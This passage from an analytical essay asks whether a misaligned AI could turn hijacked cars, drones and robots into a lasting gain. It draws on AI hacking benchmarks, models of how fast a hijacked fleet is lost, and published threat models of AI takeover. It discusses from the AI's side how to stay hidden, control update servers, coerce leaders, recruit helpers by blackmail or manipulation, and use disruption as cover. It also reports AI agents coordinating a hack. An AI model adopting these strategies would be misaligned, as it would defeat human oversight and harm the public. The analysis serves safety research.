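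An article in War on the Rocks suggests that people cause at least part of the slowness. It argues that US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, spends weeks or months on operations that could help within hours, because it inherited its methods from an intelligence agency designed to work patiently. If so, Maschmeyer's pattern partly reflects how governments work, and an AI without those habits could be faster, though it would still have to stay hidden until it acted.

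### What AI models can break into now

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how well AI models attacked a well-defended simulated network by themselves. The network, Zero Energy, is the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger defenses, and nobody deliberately left a way in.

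*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from a cyber test range that took five months to build. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

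*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several test conditions that favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. A setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had planned, one Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the newest security patches. Unlike most companies' networks, the test network was small and had no real users or cloud services. Other conditions may have held the models back, and AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results.

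Most importantly, the network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff and no AI responding to the attack. The test therefore measured how long the models took to get in, and it can't show how long they would have kept access. It also involved office computers, not vehicles.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, gives better evidence about finding new flaws in real software. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls "Elite". An AI might therefore find new ways into many products but still fail against the best-defended ones.

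Connected devices may be among the easier targets. In *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, Geller (2026) reports that AI found flaws in the built-in software of such devices, including some used in critical infrastructure. Many of these devices are hard to update, so finding their flaws quickly may help attackers more than defenders.

Attackers using AI have mostly not needed new flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that the attackers exploited only known weaknesses. Over the summer, AI models from four companies reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These cases suggest that ordinary security would still stop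 many such attacks, but they may be a poor guide to a more capable AI that had reason to save its best methods.

### How defenders use AI

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before an intruder does. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, also quotes him as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. In August, OpenAI gave approved defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders had complained that ordinary models refused too many of their requests.

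AI probably shortens some parts of the time before access is cut off more than others. It can search records for signs of an intruder, trace how the intruder got in and draft a repair, but it can't make owners bring their cars to a dealer, and carmakers still have to test software that controls brakes. In the Jeep case, most of the first year's delay would have remained even if the repair had been written instantly, because getting the software into the cars was the slow part.

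Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he expects automated defenses to struggle to keep pace. An attacker can accept that an AI agent will sometimes break things, but a company that lets an agent change its live systems may cause the outage it wanted to prevent. The defenders' disadvantage matters less in an emergency, when shutting everything down may be the right decision anyway.

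### Re-entry after a repair

The strongest reason to expect remote access to last a long time is that the intruder might get back in after being cut off. If an AI found new flaws as fast as companies repaired old ones, each repair would interrupt its access only temporarily.

Suppose defenders take an average time R to close each way in, and the AI then needs an average time F to find the next. The share of time in which it has access is

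share = R ÷ (R + F)

If defenders take 24 hours to close each way in (R), as in the Subaru case, and the AI is then locked out for 15.4 hours while it finds the next flaw (F), the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, it has access 61% of the time. If F is ten times longer, the share falls to about 13%. If defenders close each way in within an hour, with F still at 15.4 hours, the share is about 6%. An AI that searched for the next flaw while still using the last one could bring F close to zero and have access almost continuously.

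These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured F for a vehicle fleet whose owners know they are under attack. F should rise over time if the software has a limited number of flaws that the AI can find, because the AI will tend to find the easiest ones first. But companies keep adding new software, and a hurried repair can introduce a new flaw.

The formula also assumes that defenders reconnect the machines after every repair, but an operator could keep its fleet offline until it trusts the whole system. The AI could not get back in during that time, however fast it found flaws. Baidu's Wuhan fleet was off the road for about four months after an outage that apparently involved no intruder, so an operator could plausibly wait that long after a hijacking.

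The harm from keeping a machine offline depends on the machine. A robotaxi earns nothing while it is disconnected. Most private cars still drive normally without their cellular link, so a maker could cut off millions of them and their owners would lose little more than the use of a phone app. Drones that deliver medical supplies, or vehicles that emergency services rely on, would be harder to keep offline.

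### An intruder that controls the repair system

Disconnecting machines is harder if the AI already controls the systems that defenders would use to do it. A company can normally free a hijacked fleet with a single decision to send out a repair over the air. But an AI that controlled the update server might withhold the repair or replace it with its own software, and the company's screens might still show that every car had received the fix.

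Signed updates give some protection because a car should reject software without a valid signature. They give less if the intruder can also get signatures, which companies can make harder by keeping the signing system separate from the network. If the intruder can get signatures, defenders would need a way to cut off access that the AI did not control. In 2015, they used the carrier's network, which belonged to a different company from the carmaker. An operator could also switch off its servers at the power supply.

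If attackers broke into carriers as well as carmakers, there would be fewer ways to cut off their access. The players in RAND's exercise faced a scenario like this and doubted that the government could shut everything down. No AI is known to have had that much access at once, and an AI would have to hide from another set of defenders at each additional company it broke into.

The last resort is to install clean software on each machine by hand. If each car took an hour, 50 technicians could repair Waymo's 4,488 cars in about 90 hours, or nearly four days without a break. They would first have to collect the cars and make sure their own copy of the software was clean. Repairing privately owned cars would again depend on the owners, and the Jeep recall took about a year to go from 38% to 96% complete.

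## Whether the force could outlast the access that created it

A hijacked fleet would lose machines to empty batteries, tow crews and loss of access at the same time, so it would shrink faster than it would from any one of these alone. The obstacles and fear it created could remain after the last machine stopped, but this harm would not necessarily gain the intruder anything. The intruder's control of the machines, the harm and any gains could each last for a different length of time, so it helps to estimate them separately.

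### Command, aftermath and gain

An intruder's control over hijacked vehicles and drones tends to be short. Most drones must land within an hour, and a robotaxi runs out of charge within a day or two even if nobody interferes. Software on a machine might keep following the intruder's last instructions after the operator cuts the connection, so in a narrow sense the force can outlast the access. But the intruder could no longer see what the machine was doing or adapt to people's responses, and the battery would still run down.

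The aftermath can last much longer than the incident itself. Drone activity could account for at most about a quarter of Gatwick's 33-hour closure, and Baidu's cars stayed off Wuhan's roads for about four months after an incident on a single evening. Other people decide how long the aftermath lasts, and the intruder can't control it. A stalled car also blocks everyone, including anybody working for the intruder.

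What an attacker gains can outlast both the force and the access that created it. A bank robber who controls the room for five minutes may keep the money for life. Gartzke (2013), in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, writes that a "window of opportunity" is pointless unless the attacker uses it. A misaligned AI might therefore need to control the vehicles and drones for only a few hours, if in that time it could get something that people couldn't take back.

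### A model of losses and replacements

A simple model shows how the limits on command combine. It assumes that machines drop out at constant rates and independently of each other. A constant rate means that a machine hijacked five hours ago is as likely to drop out in the next hour as one hijacked just now. The rates for the different causes then add up, and the average survival time T of a machine follows from

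1/T = 1/T(energy) + 1/T(removal) + 1/T(access)

where each term on the right uses the average time a machine would last if that were the only cause of loss.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that machines would last an average of 8 hours before running out of energy, 4 hours before people removed them and 24 hours before defenders cut off access. The hourly loss rates add up to 3/24 + 6/24 + 1/24 = 10/24, so T is 2.4 hours. This is shorter than any of the three times because a machine that people haven't removed may still run out of energy.

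The number of machines left after t hours, starting from N, is

machines left = N × e^(−t/T)

Half of them are gone after about 1 hour and 40 minutes. Of 1,000 machines, about 7 are left after 12 hours.

An intruder could keep the number steady by hijacking new machines as fast as it lost the old ones:

machines held steady = new hijackings per hour × T

Keeping a force at 1,000 machines would take about 417 replacements an hour, or 5,000 over 12 hours. The replacements alone would outnumber Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488.

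The table shows what happens if one cause of loss disappears completely.

| Causes of loss | Average survival | Left of 1,000 after 12 hours | New hijackings per hour to hold 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.4 hours | 7 | 417 |
| No loss of access | 2.7 hours | 11 | 375 |
| No loss of energy | 3.4 hours | 30 | 292 |
| No removal by people | 6 hours | 135 | 167 |

With these inputs, an intruder would gain little from never losing access, because people and batteries would stop the machines anyway. Other inputs would change the order of the limits on how long the machines could run, but the shortest limit would always matter most.

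The same model shows why hijacked cars can obstruct roads for longer than the intruder can control them. People remove 600 of the 1,000 machines while the intruder still controls them. The other 400 run out of energy or lose their connection first, and if they are cars, they stay in the road. If people take 4 hours on average to remove each stalled car, the number of stalled cars peaks at about 186 after three hours. After 12 hours, 43 remain, six times as many machines as the intruder still controls.

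### Where the model breaks down

The weakest assumption is that each machine loses access separately. A robotaxi company runs all its cars through one system, and shutting that system down could end the hijackers' access to the whole fleet at once. If the shutdown comes at a random time, after 24 hours on average, and no machines are replaced, the average number remaining after 12 hours is still about 7. But that average now reflects a 61% chance that about 11 machines remain and a 39% chance that none do.

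Replacements make the difference much larger. In the original model, an intruder that hijacks 417 machines an hour can hold 1,000 of them for as long as there are new ones to hijack. If one shutdown ends all access, the intruder loses its machines and its means of hijacking more at once. The chance that it still controls any machines is 37% after one day and 5% after three. Replacement could make the force last only if the intruder kept finding new ways in and the operator kept reconnecting the fleet.

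Batteries don't run out at random either. If the machines had between zero and 16 hours of charge left, spread evenly, the average would still be 8 hours, but none would last beyond 16 without recharging.

The model's initial removal rate is probably also too high. An average of 4 hours means that removals start at 250 an hour, but 20 crews that need 45 minutes per car can remove only about 27 an hour. At that slower pace, with the other losses unchanged, the intruder would still have about 436 machines after four hours, compared with 189 in the original model. It would still run out after about 12 hours, so with these numbers slower removal wouldn't make the attack last much longer.

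### The case that the force fades too soon

Few people have written about whether an attacker could win anything lasting with hijacked civilian machines. The closest arguments are about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of human society against people's will.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND doubts that an AI could easily cause human extinction. He studied whether one could do so through nuclear war, disease or climate change, working with an engineer and a mathematician. They concluded that the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating without people afterwards. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions.

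A fleet of hijacked cars would do little to meet these conditions. Although the cars would give the AI some physical control, using them would make it much harder to hide. But causing extinction is far more difficult than making a lasting gain, so an AI could fail Vermeer's test and still get something it wanted.

A post by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run and repair the power grid. AI chips last only about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is in the heads of engineers at a few companies. An AI could first test whether it could do all this itself, but people would notice it making chips or running its own grid far more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. One reader objected that the post overstates the difficulties because it leaves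 out the perspective of an AI trying to solve them.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, accepts that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone. But she thinks they could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical work. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and builders. AI systems' dependence on human labor is therefore a strong argument against extinction but a much weaker one against other kinds of takeover.

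The fullest case for the other side is Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, in which Holden Karnofsky argues that a large population of AIs with roughly human abilities could overpower everyone. His AIs mostly behave well and wait instead of starting with a burst of hijackings, just as rebels avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. He reasons that if their hostility became obvious too early, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore first need property safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters".

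On brief attacks with hijacked machines, Karnofsky is closer to the sceptics than his conclusion suggests. In his account, an AI secures a base before it openly uses force, but an AI attacking with a hijacked fleet would have no such base. He does think AIs might by then be operating many cars, robots and military drones as part of their ordinary work. Such an AI wouldn't have to break in, but its operators could still cut off its access.

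### What a short shock would have to achieve

A brief attack could still matter if it led to something lasting. The most plausible routes to that are coercion, human helpers, delay and control of factories, and all of them depend on what people do.

Karnofsky suggests that AIs might use threats to make political leaders or the heads of AI companies cooperate. It is difficult to surrender to a hidden attacker, and Gartzke points out that someone uninvolved in the attack may send demands of their own. Victims may also agree and then break their word once they have fixed the flaw, and an attacker can't prove that it will be able to strike again.

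These objections are weaker if the victim makes a single concession that nobody can reverse. But important institutions usually require several people to approve such a concession. They would have to agree while the machines were still a threat, and in the example above half the machines are gone in less than two hours. Threats against one person's family would avoid some of these delays, but they would also give that person a reason to ask for protection and colleagues a reason to check any unusual order.

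Recruiting helpers looks more promising for an AI, and it doesn't require vehicles. Karnofsky lists manipulation, blackmail and honest promises of better treatment if the AIs end up in charge. The helpers could rent servers and buy property, and because people would officially own it all, the authorities might find the danger hard to detect. A violent hijacking might persuade a few people that the AI was going to win. But it would also start a police investigation and make the risk of helping obvious, so the AI could easily lose more helpers than it gained.

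The number of helpers depends on what the AI needs them for. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, points out in the same discussion that many of these people have to be in particular places. Even if a machine can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the rest.

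An AI could not coerce or persuade tens of millions of people with a few hours of disorder. Cotra warns, though, that a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would become very important if the number needed fell to thousands or hundreds. A smaller group might also be enough for a more modest aim, such as maintaining some servers while the rest of the economy kept working. A few helpers could do that for years, since the chips last that long and the power company would supply the electricity. This is probably the most realistic way for an AI to gain something lasting, but hijacked machines contribute very little to it.

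Delay requires less, since people only have to be stuck in traffic or busy. Vermeer and colleagues mention that hijacked vehicles could slow emergency services and military movements. But delay only helps the AI if it can finish something else in the meantime. This reverses the comparison with infantry, because the machines create the temporary disruption and something else has to follow it up.

A real case suggests how long that other work might take. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. The hack lasted several days and involved no vehicles. A few hours of blocked roads would have covered only a small part of that time, and a visible attack might have led people to look for the hidden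 one. This is one case, and a faster AI might need only a short distraction for the last step of a long operation.

Recovery from an attack could take longer as people rely more on robots. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots took over much of the repair work, too few trained people might be left to restore services. They also expect that an attack would destroy trust in robots, and that regaining it would take a massive effort. This loss of trust would prolong the recovery, but it would also leave the intruder with fewer machines to hijack, because owners would switch theirs off.

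An AI that hijacked a factory's computers would control a means of producing force without holding the building. The factory would still need electricity, deliveries and usually workers, and people could cut off all of these from outside. Karnofsky imagines that an AI headquarters could become so dangerous, and have so many human allies, that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. Camera drones that have to land within an hour could not deter a government like that. A charging site would help even less, because it would prevent only the losses from running out of charge. In the example above, unlimited charging leaves 30 machines after 12 hours instead of 7.

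### What robots that maintain and build others would change

Robots that could charge, repair and build other robots would weaken the sceptical argument more than any of these routes. Charging would end the losses from empty batteries, and repair would return some damaged machines to use. Building new machines would matter most, because the AI would no longer have to hijack every replacement and its force could outlast the access that created it.

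To maintain its force, the AI would have to keep people from removing its robots or closing the factory, as well as build new ones. A factory making six robots an hour could keep only about 14 working at any time if each lasted the 2.4 hours of the example, but about 6,000 if each lasted six weeks.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* examines how fast robots could multiply. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, expect AI to direct human workers before robots replace them. Workers might wear cameras and sensors while an AI instructed each of them. Robot factories that build more robot factories would come later. The researchers also note that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

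One estimate of how long the number of robots would initially take to double assumes today's machinery and AI that can control a robot's body as well as people control their own. American factories produce goods worth about half the value of their equipment and buildings each year, so by a naive calculation they could double that equipment in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

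A second estimate assumes that a humanoid robot costs $100,000, works day and night, and does $240,000 worth of labor a year, which would pay for the robot in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises this to one to two years, and cheaper labor lowers it to about one year. The researchers call both estimates uncertain, and elsewhere they say "a few years".

Even a one-year doubling time would be slow compared with the losses in a conflict. A robot population that doubles every year grows at a continuous rate of about 0.69 new robots per existing robot per year. If defenders also destroyed robots, the population would shrink unless the average robot survived their attacks for more than 1/0.69 years, or about 17 months. Self-building robots would therefore help an AI far more during a long peace, when people welcomed them and helped build them, than after a sudden hijacking.

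### How near such robots are in 2026

Robots already help make other robots. On September 12, 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou that can make 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). UBTECH's own robots stack, load and carry there alongside human staff. The line finishes a robot every 10 minutes. At that rate it would make more than 50,000 a year if it never stopped, so the stated capacity implies that it runs about a fifth of the time.

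People still do much of the assembly at other humanoid robot factories. Photographs in the Associated Press's *China can build humanoids at scale* (2026) show workers assembling robots and their legs at a new Beijing factory in May. The American company Figure plans to use its humanoids on its own production line, according to its *BotQ*. In 2026, Figure raised its output from one robot a day to one an hour, but this took hundreds of outside suppliers and more than 150 workstations. Just over 80% of the robots pass the final tests the first time. Figure has also had to build a field service operation to repair them, and it is still dealing with rare failures that appeared only once many robots were in use.

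Building a robot that can do a repair crew's work is harder than building robots in large numbers. SigmaLive's *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, which republishes a Reuters investigation from August 2026, reports that humanoids are still too slow and error-prone for most industrial work. A staff member at a training center in Liuzhou said the robots did simple tasks at 20% of a person's speed but might catch up in two to three years. A robot that has learned a task at one workstation may fail when the lighting or the object changes, and repairs after an attack would involve many such changes.

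Small error rates also add up in long jobs. The robot maker Galbot says its machines succeed more than 95% of the time when fetching items in pharmacies. If a repair had 20 steps and a robot got each one right 95% of the time, it would finish the repair without a mistake only 36% of the time. It could often try again, but some mistakes would damage the machine it was repairing.

The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly. About 20,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, according to SigmaLive. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 for the first three quarters of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. These totals depend on what counts as a humanoid. UBTECH reported selling 16,123 in the first half of the year, but only 921 were full-size, Gasgoo reports. Many humanoids also aren't doing useful work yet. Up to 70% of those made in China in the first half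 of 2026 may have gone to training centers, according to The Economist's *China is spending big on training*.

Some robots are meant for work that an AI would depend on. SigmaLive reports that China's State Grid plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to maintain the power grid and inspect substations. If they work well, fewer people will be needed to keep the electricity on, which will lower Cotra's count of the people who sustain AI.

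Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI systems will be able to sustain and expand themselves without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years, and possibly within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their software, which could improve quickly and then run on existing robots. Lee thinks weak hands, short battery life and the cost of repairs matter more. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out is not much use, however good its software is. He also expects companies to keep pairing cheap specialized machines with people who do the last few percent of the work, because this costs less than a robot that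 can do everything.

Lee agrees that an AI could run a society with willing human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, and he hopes people would refuse. Cotra wants researchers to map which physical jobs AI production still needs people for, and to track how the number changes. Her figure, also tens of millions, is a guess for now.
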